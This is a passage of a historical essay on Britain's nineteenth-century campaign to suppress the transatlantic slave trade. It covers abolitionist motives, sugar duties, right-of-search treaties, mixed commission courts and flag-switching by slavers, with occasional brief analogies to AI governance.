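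Williams also argued that the profits of slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, and more recent research supports this part of his work. The University of Warwick's *The Story of Britain’s Industrial Revolution* (2024) reports research in which slavery investment raised total income by more than 40 per cent in the regions most involved. If anything, this makes abolition harder to explain by economic interest.

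Scholars still dispute how capitalism and abolition were connected. David Brion Davis thought that an attack on ancient forms of bondage suited industrialists who were comfortable with wage labour. Thomas Haskell argued that long-distance trade taught people to trace the distant consequences of their actions, and that they then applied this habit to slavery. Stamatov objects that industrialists in France and Catalonia sided with slavery. He adds that British slave traders were among the most sophisticated market operators of their time, but none joined the abolitionists.

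Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, offer an explanation that avoids these objections. They argue that the Industrial Revolution shifted power in British society toward groups with little stake in slavery, which could then push for reforms that matched their values. In this account, economic change explains the timing of the reforms, but the groups could have held these values sincerely and not to disguise a profit motive.

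Other historians put more weight on resistance by enslaved people. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists it beside the humanitarian and economic explanations of the 1807 act. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin cites economic factors, while Gelien Matthews points to the revolutionary actions of enslaved people. Resistance also affected opinion in Britain. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public.

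This is more relevant to Britain's own abolition than to its campaign against the foreign slave trade. A country that had simply stopped profiting from slavery would have had good reason to buy cheap Cuban sugar and leave Cuba alone.

### What the abolitionists wanted

Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, supplied nearly all of the abolition movement's money and organisation. They included Quakers, Baptists, Congregationalists and Methodists. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the three largest groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of English adults in 1807 and about 6 per cent by the mid-1830s.

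Many Dissenters believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. Quakers asked in the pamphlet that began mass agitation in 1783 whether an evil as great as the slave trade could go unpunished, and many saw Britain's loss of its American colonies that year as the punishment. The law also barred Dissenters from universities and various public offices, and colonial authorities persecuted their missionaries in the West Indies. Dissenters regarded the planters, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as parts of one corrupt system, so for them an attack on slavery was also an attack on the people who oppressed them in England.

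For this reason, Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the movement mainly aimed to reform Britain, and that sympathy for distant strangers would not have been enough to make people accept such high costs. Some supporters expected to bear part of the cost themselves. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they thought they would lose exports to Africa if it were abolished.

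British abolitionists had two reasons to care about the foreign slave trade after Britain banned its own in 1807. British subjects went on trading under other flags, and British ports fitted out slave ships, so Britain still bore some of the guilt. Some abolitionists also feared that slavery abroad would corrupt Britain's morals. The Unitarian Russell Lant Carpenter argued in 1851 that if Britain did not reform America, America would corrupt Britain.

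The first major demand for action abroad came in 1814. The peace treaty with France that May allowed the French to continue slave trading for another five years. In June, British abolitionists collected a record 750,000 signatures on petitions. Kaufmann and Pape credit the campaign with forcing the government to seek universal abolition at the peace negotiations in Vienna, although Britain obtained few useful concessions there. The planters had their own reason to dislike a revival of the French colonies, but very few of the signatories can have owned West Indian estates.

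The 1814 campaign is strong evidence that a large public wanted the foreign slave trade banned on moral grounds, only seven years after Britain had banned its own. But it did not lead directly to the escalation of the 1830s. Abolitionists found that planters treated their slaves no better after imports stopped, and from 1823 they campaigned to free the slaves in Britain's own colonies. In May 1833 they presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. The movement gave most of its attention to Cuba and Brazil only after it had won emancipation. This sequence fits a movement that put reform at home first. It is hard to explain if competition was the driving force, because the planters' losses had been growing since 1807.

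### How a minority moved governments

Committed abolitionists never came close to a majority in Parliament. Before 1807, Wilberforce could count on about thirty members of the Commons. They succeeded because politicians with other priorities needed them, an arrangement that Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite measures. The abolitionists had no votes to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. Politicians who helped them gained only the approval of a popular movement.

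In 1807 this approval was useful to conservatives who had spent years repressing reformers and wanted to look responsive to the public. They found abolition easier to concede than a wider franchise or equal rights for Catholics, because its costs fell mostly overseas. Dissenters gained more direct power after the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote to much of the middle class. They made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, while the two main parties were 4 to 16 per cent of the vote apart in elections from 1835 to 1857. Governments of either party usually decided it was safer to go along with the abolitionists than resist them.

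Lester takes this as support for the historian Moses Nwulia's view that British intervention was mostly "the humanitarianism of self-interest". That may be fair to the politicians, but they stood to gain office, and intervention could win it for them only because a bloc of voters wanted slavery ended and was prepared to pay for it. The politicians were responding to a moral demand from the electorate, not trying to protect Britain from Cuban competition.

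National prestige also played a part. Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that in 1807 Parliament expected the American Congress to end slave imports the following year and wanted to deny the Americans the moral credit. Later, foreign governments were suspicious of Britain's motives, and Britain had staked so much of its reputation on suppressing the trade that giving up would have looked like defeat. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that opposition from abroad may have strengthened British resolve.

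The campaign also gave some people a professional interest in continuing it. The Foreign Office set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821, and James Stephen, a committed abolitionist, held high posts in the Colonial Office until 1847. Naval officers could earn prize money by capturing slave ships, although Burroughs points out that they risked having to compensate the owners themselves if a court ruled a capture illegal. Burroughs treats morality as one motive among several, and criticises older naval histories for attributing the squadron to philanthropy alone. Prize money and departmental routine help to explain why the campaign lasted, but they became motives only after Britain had decided to suppress the trade.

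### Sugar

For about twelve years after emancipation, Britain taxed foreign sugar so heavily that hardly anyone could afford it. Absell (2025) calculates in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* that the duty averaged 288 per cent of the price between 1834 and 1846. This policy served both the planters, who kept the home market to themselves, and the abolitionists, who wanted to keep British money away from the slave owners of Cuba and Brazil. Their alliance is the closest the British case comes to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year.

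| Period | Duty on British colonial sugar | Duty on foreign slave-grown sugar |
|---|---|---|
| May 1840 to February 1845 | 25 shillings | 66 shillings |
| March 1845 to July 1846 | 14 shillings | 63 shillings |
| August 1846 | 14 shillings | 21 shillings |
| 1854 | Equal | Equal |

These are Absell's figures for a hundredweight (about 51 kilograms) of muscovado, an unrefined brown sugar.

The arrangement divided the Dissenters' loyalties, because most of them also believed in free trade. In 1841 the Whig government of Lord Melbourne proposed to end the preference for colonial sugar. Most abolitionists cared more about ending slavery than about free trade, and they opposed the change because they thought it would raise the demand for slaves and discredit Britain's stand against slavery abroad. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took their side. Thirty-three Whig members deserted Melbourne,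 and his government fell.

Five years later the abolitionists lost. West Indian sugar had become scarce after freed slaves were no longer bound to the plantations. Absell reports that supply fell by an average of 26 per cent between 1838 and 1850, and that the price in Britain rose to a twenty-year high. In July 1846 the new prime minister, Lord John Russell, moved to equalise the duties.

Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition, told the Commons that cheap foreign sugar would both be unjust to British planters and stimulate the slave trade. He thought that almost any Englishman would cheerfully pay an extra penny a pound for sugar to prevent this.

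Some of Russell's supporters admitted that the slave trade would grow, but thought cheaper food for the working class and more government revenue were worth it. Others pointed out that people on the Continent would eat the slave-grown sugar if the British did not, which is the leakage argument applied to a trade restriction. A third group, including Peel, said that free labour could defeat slavery only by beating it in open competition. The Commons passed the act by 265 votes to 135.

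Absell estimates that the lower duty on foreign sugar was associated with a 31 to 43 per cent rise in sugar consumption. Sugar from Brazil and Cuba accounted for 57 per cent of the benefit to consumers. The gain to the British economy as a whole was negligible, because the West Indian colonies' losses offset the consumers' gains. The harm to Africans was much greater. Kaufmann and Pape report that slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year in the late 1840s, close to the all-time peak, largely because the lower duty increased demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

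Meanwhile the West Africa Squadron was at its greatest strength, and Britain was sending about thirty warships to stop the slave trade while British shoppers were helping to pay for it.

Kaufmann and Pape describe 1846 as the only time that mass opposition overcame the abolitionists. The opponents were consumers, who are easy to overlook when arguing that restraint gives a state a reason to bind its rivals. Unrestrained rivals sell goods cheaply, and their customers have an interest in keeping them unrestrained. If a state capped its own AI developers, businesses that wanted to use better foreign models would have the same interest.

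### The vote on the patrols

William Hutt, a member of Parliament, led the campaign's opponents. In 1845 he asked the Commons how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British smugglers. Sullivan records in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* that a select committee under Hutt investigated whether the campaign was working. In 1850 Hutt moved that Britain end its anti-slavery patrols. Kaufmann and Pape note that the Commons refused partly because of arguments about national prestige.

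*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to trace how the patrols grew, how well they worked and why Britain kept paying for them. To explain Britain's continued support, Gwee and Tan analysed parliamentary votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they found that the dominant factor was ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, and that Britain gained no direct economic benefit from the patrols.

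This is more direct evidence of motive than speeches or petitions, because the members had to choose whether to go on paying. It still leaves some doubt about whose principles counted, since a member with many Dissenting voters might have supported the squadron out of conviction or out of fear for his seat. Kaufmann and Pape give that fear a large role. A vote against the patrols was also not necessarily a vote for commercial interests. Burroughs notes that some contemporaries thought the navy was making the crossing worse for the captives, because it left the trade to more ruthless captains who packed in as many people as they could. Neither complication gives much support to the competitive explanation. The planters had more reason than ever to want Cuba and Brazil cut off from Africa, since they were losing their protected market, but they had very few votes.

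Cost may explain much of the difference between the decisions of 1846 and 1850. In Kaufmann and Pape's table, higher sugar prices cost Britain nearly five times as much as the whole diplomatic, legal and naval effort. Parliament gave up the more expensive measure against foreign slavery in 1846 and kept the cheaper one in 1850. But it never reversed Britain's own abolition, which cost far more than either.

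## How the right-of-search treaties worked

The patrols that the Commons voted to keep in 1850 needed other governments' consent. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but in peacetime its warships had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, even one carrying hundreds of captives. Britain therefore had to ask each state for a right of search, which is permission to stop and inspect that state's merchant ships.

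### Why Britain needed permission

A state at war could stop neutral ships to check their nationality and look for goods meant for the enemy. If its officers found grounds to seize a ship, they took it before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. During the Napoleonic Wars, the Royal Navy also used this power against slave ships.

British courts helped by putting the burden of proof on the slaver. In 1810 the appeal court in London heard the case of the *Amedie*, an American ship that was carrying 105 captives to Cuba when a British warship seized it (Martinez 2008, *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*). The court presumed that the slave trade was illegal unless the owner could show that his own country allowed it. American law did not, so he lost the ship. The same rule could also protect slavers. In 1813 the High Court of Admiralty gave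 back a Swedish ship because the Swedish government had licensed its voyage (Brito 2023, *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*).

Britain lost the right to search neutral ships when peace came, and captures soon dwindled. By Martinez's count, 17 per cent of the known slaving voyages that began in 1810 ended in Britain's colonial admiralty courts, compared with 2 per cent of those that began in 1817.

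The High Court of Admiralty settled the law in *Le Louis* (1817), a case about a French ship that left Martinique for Africa in January 1816. In March the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* tried to stop it off Cape Mesurada, in what is now Liberia. The Crown alleged that the French crew fought back, killing eight of the cutter's men and wounding twelve. The ship was not yet carrying slaves, but the Crown said that those aboard had bargained for twelve. A court in Sierra Leone, a British colony in West Africa, condemned the ship, so its owner lost it. On appeal, the Crown's lawyers argued that France had already banned the slave trade, and that men with "hands stained with blood" could not ask a court to return their property.

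The judge, Sir William Scott, reversed the decision in December 1817. He reasoned that all states are equal and independent, so each has an equal right to use the open sea without interruption. He recognised only two exceptions, war and piracy. A state at war may defend itself by stopping supplies from reaching its enemy, but only until the war ends. Scott did not regard slave traders as pirates, because they did not attack ships of every nation and some governments still permitted their business. France's promise to ban the trade did not help the Crown, because France had never agreed to let British officers enforce the ban. Without a right to search there could be no right to seize, whatever the search found. Scott accepted that universal abolition would be hard to achieve by consent, but wrote that "the difficulty of the attainment will not legalise measures that are otherwise illegal".

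The government had already changed course before Scott gave judgment. It had acknowledged in July 1816 that peacetime searches were illegal, and it had signed search treaties with Portugal and Spain. Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, a research project on European security after 1815, argues that the verdict made abolitionist policy more secure. At the congresses of Aachen in 1818 and Verona in 1822, Britain also urged other states to declare the slave trade piracy, which would have let any navy stop a slave ship without a treaty. No group of states agreed to this until 1841.

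### What each state conceded

France and Spain both refused Britain's first offers. In 1814 the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, offered France either cash or a West Indian island in return for its cooperation. Britain also offered Spain a loan of ten million Spanish dollars for immediate abolition. Castlereagh had little enthusiasm for the work and remarked privately that "morals were never well taught by the sword", but he persisted because of the public outcry over the French peace treaty.

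Martinez and Brito describe the agreements that followed.

| Agreement | What the other side conceded | What Britain gave |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna declaration, February 1815 | A condemnation of the trade, with no date for ending it and no right of search | Nothing comparable to the payments below |
| Portugal, January 1815 | A ban on its slave trade north of the equator | £300,000 and the rest of a £600,000 loan |
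| Portugal, July 1817 | Mutual search and joint courts to enforce that ban | The same £300,000, still unpaid, with interest |
| Spain, September 1817 | A ban north of the equator at once and everywhere from May 1820; mutual search and joint courts | £400,000 |
| Netherlands, May 1818 | Mutual search and joint courts to enforce a ban agreed in 1814 | Little persuasion needed |
| France, 1831 and 1833 | Mutual search in certain zones | Trial of French ships in French courts |
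| Quintuple Treaty, December 1841 | Mutual search; the slave trade treated as piracy | Trial of each state's ships in its own courts |

At the Congress of Vienna, eight powers called the slave trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality", but each kept the right to decide when to end it. Martinez describes the declaration as soft law at best. It was mainly useful later, when British negotiators could remind governments that they had accepted the principle.

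Portugal relied heavily on British military and financial support, and Martinez attributes its agreement in 1815 to "bribery and threats". Portugal gave up fairly little, because most of its slave trade was with Brazil and the trade south of the equator remained legal. Britain's £400,000 payment to Spain was compensation partly for ships Britain had seized during the war and partly for the losses abolition would cause.

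The payments were small. Britain paid Portugal and Spain a total of £700,000 in cash, while Parliament later paid £20 million to slave owners in Britain's own colonies. Martinez finds that the payments were far less than the two countries would lose by ending their slave trade. A government would therefore come out ahead only if it took the money and ignored the ban. British diplomats spent years reminding both governments that they had already been paid.

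Brazil joined the system in 1826 in exchange for British recognition of its independence. France held out until 1831 and obtained easier terms, which Denmark, Haiti, the Hanseatic cities of northern Germany and three Italian states later accepted. Even these weaker terms had some effect, since few slavers used the French flag after 1831. But France suspended mutual search in 1845.

Austria, Prussia and Russia joined Britain in the Quintuple Treaty, which France signed but did not ratify. Austria, Prussia and Russia had no significant maritime empires, so they gave up very little. Britain benefited because slavers could no longer expect protection from those three states' flags.

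### The capture and trial of the Maria da Gloria

The joint courts, called mixed commissions, each had judges from two states and ruled on captured slave ships. Each treaty normally set up one court in a British possession and one in the partner's territory. Castlereagh told Parliament in 1818 that foreign states would not submit to British courts in peacetime, so a mixed court was the only way to get captures judged.

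Under the treaties, an officer who boarded a suspected slave ship had to be at least a lieutenant and had to search "in the most mild manner". He normally could not search a ship in a port or within range of guns on shore. He read the ship's papers and looked in the hold. If he seized the ship, he filled in a form recording its condition, its provisions and how many men, women, boys and girls it held, with the sick listed separately from the healthy. He was liable for a wrongful seizure, so he had good reason to be careful, although the government usually covered some or all of the cost.

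A small British crew then sailed the ship to a mixed commission. Joseph Denman, a young lieutenant, for example, took the *Maria da Gloria* to Rio de Janeiro. The treaties generally required captives to stay aboard until the court had ruled. Under the Portuguese convention of 1817, the purpose of this rule was to reduce the owners' losses if the court returned the ship. The wait could be deadly. Between two and 31 people died on each of the ten Portuguese ships that went before the Sierra Leone court in the second half of 1838.

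At the court, a registrar collected the ship's papers and put a standard list of questions to witnesses from both crews. The judges usually read his summary instead of hearing the witnesses, and they rarely heard from the captives. Representatives of the captor and the owner then argued the case before one judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of two arbitrators, one from each country, who cast the deciding vote. Neither side could appeal. Martinez gives the normal time limit as twenty days, but cases took from a few days to several months.

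The British and Brazilian commission in Rio refused the case because it considered the ship Portuguese. Denman's crew took the ship back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone, where a British and Portuguese commission could hear the case. The Portuguese seats were vacant, so the British judges sat alone, and they still ruled against the navy. They concluded that the Portuguese treaty gave them no power to condemn the ship because the warship had captured it south of the equator. They returned the ship to its owner, and it set out across the Atlantic again with the surviving captives.

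Denman spent four months aboard and became an ardent abolitionist. In October 1834 Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary, told the Rio commissioners that they had been wrong. They should have treated the ship as Brazilian, he said, because its owner lived in Rio and a merchant's nationality depended on where he lived and did business.

If either commission had condemned the ship, the two governments would have auctioned it and shared the proceeds, with part going to the captors. Slavers often bought such ships back, so some later treaties required the authorities to break them up. The commissions had no power to try the crew. They would have given the captives certificates of freedom and recorded their names, ages and identifying marks in a register. Brito notes that some freed Africans were still exploited, both in slave-holding countries and in British colonies, where emigration schemes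 supplied plantations with them.

Martinez calls the commissions the first international human rights courts. Haslam, in *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, examines four Sierra Leone cases, including the *Maria da Gloria*, and finds that a commission's power to free people depended on whether the search and seizure had been legal, not on any rights the captives held as human beings. The outcome for the people on the *Maria da Gloria* fits Haslam's account better, although the commissions freed tens of thousands of others.

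### Ships without captives aboard

Under the 1817 treaties, the British navy could not detain a ship unless it had slaves aboard. A slaver could lie off the African coast in full view of a British warship, carrying chains, food and water for hundreds of people, and the warship's captain could not seize it until it had loaded them. In 1826 Commodore Bullen seized a Brazilian ship whose papers authorised it to carry 550 slaves. He sent it to Sierra Leone as a test case, with little hope of success. He was blockading seven more Brazilian ships at Whydah, but did not dare seize them because of the personal risk.

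Waiting until the captives were on board was a poor alternative. Slavers usually sailed at night, and warships often lost sight of them. Crews also increasingly threw captives overboard so that the navy would have no grounds for seizing the ship.

As a partial remedy, Spain agreed in 1822 and Portugal in 1823 that a court could condemn a ship that had carried slaves earlier in the same voyage. Judges in these cases had to rely on papers, witnesses and even the smell of the hold.

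The equipment clause solved more of the problem. It was a treaty term that let a court condemn a ship for its slaving gear even with no slaves aboard. The list included:

- open gratings where a merchant ship would have closed hatches
- spare planks cut to make a slave deck
- shackles or handcuffs
- far more water, food, mess-tubs or matting than the crew could need
- an unusually large boiler for cooking.

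Any one of these was enough unless the owner could show an innocent purpose. The clause let officers act on preparations instead of waiting for the offence. Anyone inspecting AI facilities would also have to choose between the two.

The Netherlands accepted the clause in 1823 and Spain in 1835. Portugal did not accept it until 1842, after Britain had begun seizing Portuguese slavers under British law. In the meantime, an empty slaver was safer under Portuguese colours than Spanish ones. In 1838 the Sierra Leone judges condemned several ships with Portuguese flags and papers as Spanish, because of where their owners lived or where the ships traded. Much of the trade had moved from one flag to another because only some states had accepted the clause, which is a form of leakage.

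Brazil never accepted the clause, but British judges reinterpreted the existing treaty and began to condemn empty Brazilian ships anyway. Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges who objected probably had the better legal argument.

At least 225 of the ships the commissions condemned had no slaves aboard. They could have carried 90,000 people, at about 400 per ship, but Martinez warns that traders may have put many of those people on other ships. Captain Henry Matson, who had served on the West African coast, told Parliament that the trade there fell a great deal after Spain accepted the clause.

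The navy's pay still gave officers some reason to wait until a slave ship had loaded its captives. From 1830 the bounty was £5 for each person freed, while a later bounty for empty ships was £4 per ton. If a 150-ton ship could hold 400 people, it would have been worth £2,000 to its captors full and £600 empty, before deductions.

### Cases heard and people freed

*The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (Bethell 1966) is the main source for the usual totals of more than 600 cases and nearly 80,000 people freed. A newer count by Eltis, which Brito cites, is 86,012 people freed, about 65,000 of them at Sierra Leone. Martinez's figures for outcomes at five locations come from a database of slaving voyages.

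| Location | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Sierra Leone was close to the main patrols and had a helpful colonial government, while the commissions in Havana and Rio faced open public hostility.

From 1830 to 1845, an average of nearly 19 per cent of known slaving voyages ended in a case before a mixed commission. The share peaked at 39 per cent for voyages that began in 1835, the year Spain accepted the equipment clause. These percentages are probably too high, because the list of known voyages draws partly on court records.

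In the 25 years after they opened in 1819, the commissions freed roughly one person for every fifteen that slavers carried across the Atlantic. Slavers carried about 1.3 million people in that period, based on Kaufmann and Pape's average of 525,000 a decade. British admiralty courts freed another 73,114, many of them after Britain began using its own courts again in 1839.

According to Nelson (2015), in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World*, scholars have generally thought that the commissions did not deter slave traders. William Smith, a former judge at Sierra Leone, told Parliament that suppression had failed because "the demand for slaves will always create a supply". But the price of slaves rose considerably during the campaign, and insurance sometimes became more expensive or impossible to get. The treaties probably made slaving riskier and less profitable, but the profits still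 attracted traders while Cuba and Brazil kept buying slaves.

### Power, standing and mutual search

Britain asked different things of different states. *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy* (Keene, 2007) compares the treaties Britain made with European powers, new American republics, Muslim rulers and chiefs on the West African coast. Keene argues that the terms varied with a partner's standing as well as its strength. Lawyers of the period treated "civilised" nations as formal equals and placed other peoples outside that group.

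Power explains some of the variation in treaty terms. France never accepted mixed commissions, and the United States refused mutual search until 1862, while Spain, Portugal and Brazil accepted both much earlier. But power does not explain why weak states such as Tuscany and Haiti got the same easy terms as France, or why the Netherlands readily agreed to some of the strictest. The Dutch had already banned the trade and had little left to lose.

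Keene's argument fits West Africa best. Chiefs there promised to forbid slave exports, and some treaties gave Britain or France the right to enforce the ban in the chiefs' territory. Britain did not obtain such a right from France or Spain. The new American republics fell between these two groups. Chile, Uruguay and several others accepted search and trial at Sierra Leone, but refused to host commissions and appointed no judges. A state's standing therefore explains the broad classes of treaty better than it explains the differences among European states, where a government's strength and its stake in the trade mattered more.

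The search treaties gave both parties equal rights, so a Brazilian warship could stop a British merchant ship just as a British warship could stop a Brazilian one. But Britain supplied nearly all the naval force and made the vast majority of captures, and few British ships were at risk because of Britain's own ban. Brito calls the mutual right a "façade" behind which other states gave Britain part of their power over their own citizens.

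The courts were not much more equal. Of the 109 cases that the British and Brazilian commission heard at Sierra Leone, British judges decided 81 without a Brazilian colleague, because Brazil was often slow to fill its seat. The two judges agreed in 18 of the other 28. In the remaining ten, the British judge voted to condemn the ship and the Brazilian judge voted to release it, and the arbitrator, who was chosen by lot, sided with his own country's judge every time.

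The treaties' formal equality restrained Britain to some extent. It gave partner governments a seat on the court and grounds for protest, and the Rio commissions released more than a third of the ships they judged. British judges also released the *Maria da Gloria* when no foreign judge sat with them.

At Aachen in 1818, Russia proposed a more mutual system, in which a neutral international body with its own council, courts and naval force could search ships under any flag. The British government doubted that "so novel and so complicated a system" would work and kept negotiating treaties with one state at a time. Under most of those treaties, the Royal Navy did nearly all the searching.

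## How other states responded to British pressure

The patrols and courts made slaving riskier, but for more than thirty years they did little to reduce it. Kaufmann and Pape's average of 525,000 people a decade, for 1811 to 1850, is probably too low. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of slaving voyages, estimates that a total of 1,770,978 enslaved people left Africa between 1826 and 1850, or about 708,000 a decade.

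*Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan 2010) gives an average of 80,000 people a year for 1780–1810. If that rate held in 1801–10, about 2.85 million people left Africa in 1811–50, or around 710,000 a decade. Kaufmann and Pape may have counted arrivals, but that would not explain the difference. By Burroughs's totals, about one captive in seven never reached the Americas, so arrivals would still have been about 610,000 a decade.

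By the higher figure, the mixed commissions freed about one in twenty of the people slavers carried, rather than one in fifteen, which makes Britain's record at sea look worse. Burroughs writes that the navy intercepted more than 1,600 slave ships carrying about 160,000 captives between 1808 and 1867, which is also roughly one in twenty.

| Carrier | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 | 1851–1866 |
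|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 748,612 | 283,959 | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673,167 | 1,160,601 | 1,299,969 | 9,309 |
| France | 433,061 | 135,815 | 68,074 | 0 |
| United States | 67,443 | 109,545 | 1,850 | 476 |
| Netherlands | 40,773 | 2,669 | 357 | 0 |
| Denmark and Baltic | 39,199 | 16,316 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6,415 | 168,087 | 400,728 | 215,824 |
| Total | 2,008,670 | 1,876,992 | 1,770,978 | 225,609 |

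These are SlaveVoyages' estimates of how many people each nation's ships took from Africa. Britain had been the largest carrier at the end of the eighteenth century. A generation after it withdrew, the total trade was only 12 per cent smaller. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried nearly twice as many people as before, and Spanish ships, which had hardly taken part, carried 400,000. The trade collapsed only after 1850, and nearly all of what remained was Spanish.

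Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. Voyage data can't confirm that division of credit, but they show that Britain's share depends heavily on how much credit it deserves for ending the Brazilian trade. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried 96 per cent of the captives in 1826–50. Britain therefore ended 96 per cent of the trade as it stood in those years if it deserves all the credit for stopping these ships, but only 59 per cent if it deserves half the credit for stopping the Portuguese and Brazilian ones.

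### States with little to lose

Denmark banned the slave trade before Britain did. In March 1792 its government decreed that slave imports into the Danish West Indies and exports from Danish forts on the Gold Coast would end on 1 January 1803. Morgan reports that Danish ministers were convinced Britain and France would soon abolish their own trades and then put pressure on smaller slave-trading nations. The ministers wanted to avoid a clash at sea with either country.

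Britain abolished the slave trade later than Denmark had forecast. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords did not ratify the decision, and Parliament took another fifteen years to end the trade. Denmark had therefore complied with a British policy that did not yet exist. This is the clearest case of a state acting only because it expected pressure, which saves the other state much of the effort of applying it.

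Denmark also had little to lose, because the slave trade mattered little to its economy as a whole and its African forts were expensive to maintain. The minister behind the decree, Ernst Schimmelmann, owned more slaves than anyone else in the Danish West Indies and was a leading shareholder in Denmark's slave-trading company. He gave planters more than ten years to prepare.

The United States did not need British pressure to stop importing slaves. Congress passed its ban three weeks before the final vote in the Commons, and the American constitution had made 1808 the likely date since 1787. Morgan notes that most Southern planters either did not feel threatened by the ban or favoured it, because the slave population was growing through births. That population rose from under one million in 1800 to four million by the Civil War.

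Brazil, by contrast, needed new captives every year. Plantation owners worked slaves so hard, and traders brought so many more men than women, that deaths exceeded births. Without imports the slave population would shrink, as it did after 1850. A ban on the trade therefore threatened a Brazilian coffee planter's whole workforce, while it cost a Virginian planter nothing or even raised the value of the people he owned. Cuba also kept buying captives for its sugar estates.

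### Changing flags

The states that gave up the slave trade could not prevent other states' subjects from taking it over, and a slave ship could often change nationality just by changing its papers. Burroughs describes captains who carried several flags and sets of papers and chose among them according to where they were and which treaties were in force. If a naval officer boarded the ship, the captain could produce forged proof that it came from a country whose ships Britain had no right to search.

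Each new treaty therefore left slavers with one fewer flag to use and made the remaining flags more valuable. To stop them from switching flags, Britain would have needed an effective agreement with every maritime state, which Kaufmann and Pape point out it never had. Slavers favoured the American flag because the United States refused to let Britain search its ships and searched few itself. SlaveVoyages attributes only 1,850 captives to American carriers in 1826–50, but it sorts voyages by national carrier, so its Brazilian or Spanish totals may include captives on ships that flew the American flag when a British cruiser came into view.

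*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the British campaign against the Brazilian slave trade, reports that traders also used fast ships to outrun the patrols and old ones as decoys, bought insurance against capture, and formed an association that spread losses among its members. It cites an estimate that the patrols stopped only about 10 per cent of the traffic in the 1830s. Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's successor as the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, quoted a Customs House rule of thumb that nobody could suppress an illegal trade whose profit exceeded 30 per cent.

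### A law for the English to see

In 1826 Brazil promised to make the slave trade illegal within three years of ratifying a treaty with Britain, and the trade became illegal under the treaty in March 1830. A Brazilian law of 7 November 1831 went further by prohibiting slave imports and declaring free any slave brought in from then on.

Brazilians called it a law "for the English to see". The phrase now describes anything done purely for show, according to Campbell's *Making Abolition Brazilian*. Graden's *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* reports that traders landed an estimated 718,000 Africans, all of them free under the law's terms, between its passing and the end of the trade in 1851.

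Brazilian officials openly admitted the failure. In March 1836 the president of Bahia, a province with a large slave population, told its assembly that the smuggling went on as scandalously as ever and that no one had yet been punished for it. According to Graden, traffickers could afford to pay provincial governors, police, judges, juries, customs officers, port workers, and residents of the coast where they landed their captives.

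A government in Rio that wanted to enforce the law would have struggled to do so. In 1834 a liberal reform gave more power to the provinces, which then fell into a violent struggle over who would exercise it. The planters needed workers, the traders had money and friends in politics, and European demand for coffee, sugar and cotton was booming. *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* describes successive governments as largely "unable or unwilling" to enforce the law. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government that isn't keeping an agreement it signed is unable or unwilling to do so, and the distinction became important in 1850.

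### France and the United States refuse

France and the United States were strong enough to reject British terms openly. In 1831, under the new and fairly liberal July Monarchy, France had agreed that each country's navy could search the other's merchant ships. In 1841, French anger at British officers for stopping French merchant ships grew into a major dispute. Kaufmann and Pape report that French newspapers from 1840 to 1845 were full of accusations about Britain's motives. In 1845, Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension.

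The timing suggests that the dispute was about more than the searches. Britain and France had backed opposite sides in a crisis over Egyptian influence in Syria in 1840, and their informal alliance was already in trouble. France had granted Britain the right of search when the two were on friendly terms, but found it intolerable once Britain became a rival. The quarrel over search then made the wider relationship harder to repair. Kaufmann and Pape regard this damage as the campaign's most serious consequence for British security, because it pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia that it would rather have avoided.

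French abolitionists also suffered for their ties to Britain. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society had given them money and organisational help, and after 1840 they came under extreme pressure to dissociate themselves from anything British. They could not admit that France was behind England on abolition. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, which ended French participation in the trade, but Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to that year's revolution and its republican ideals.

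In 1841 Britain asserted a smaller claim against the United States, a "right of visit" that would let an officer board a ship flying the American flag only to check whether it was entitled to fly it. The Americans saw little difference between visiting and searching, and the dispute grew into a war scare. For a short time in 1840, officers of the two navies on the African coast had worked together under their own agreement, the Paine–Tucker accord. Burroughs notes that no other squadrons co-operated so closely during the campaign.

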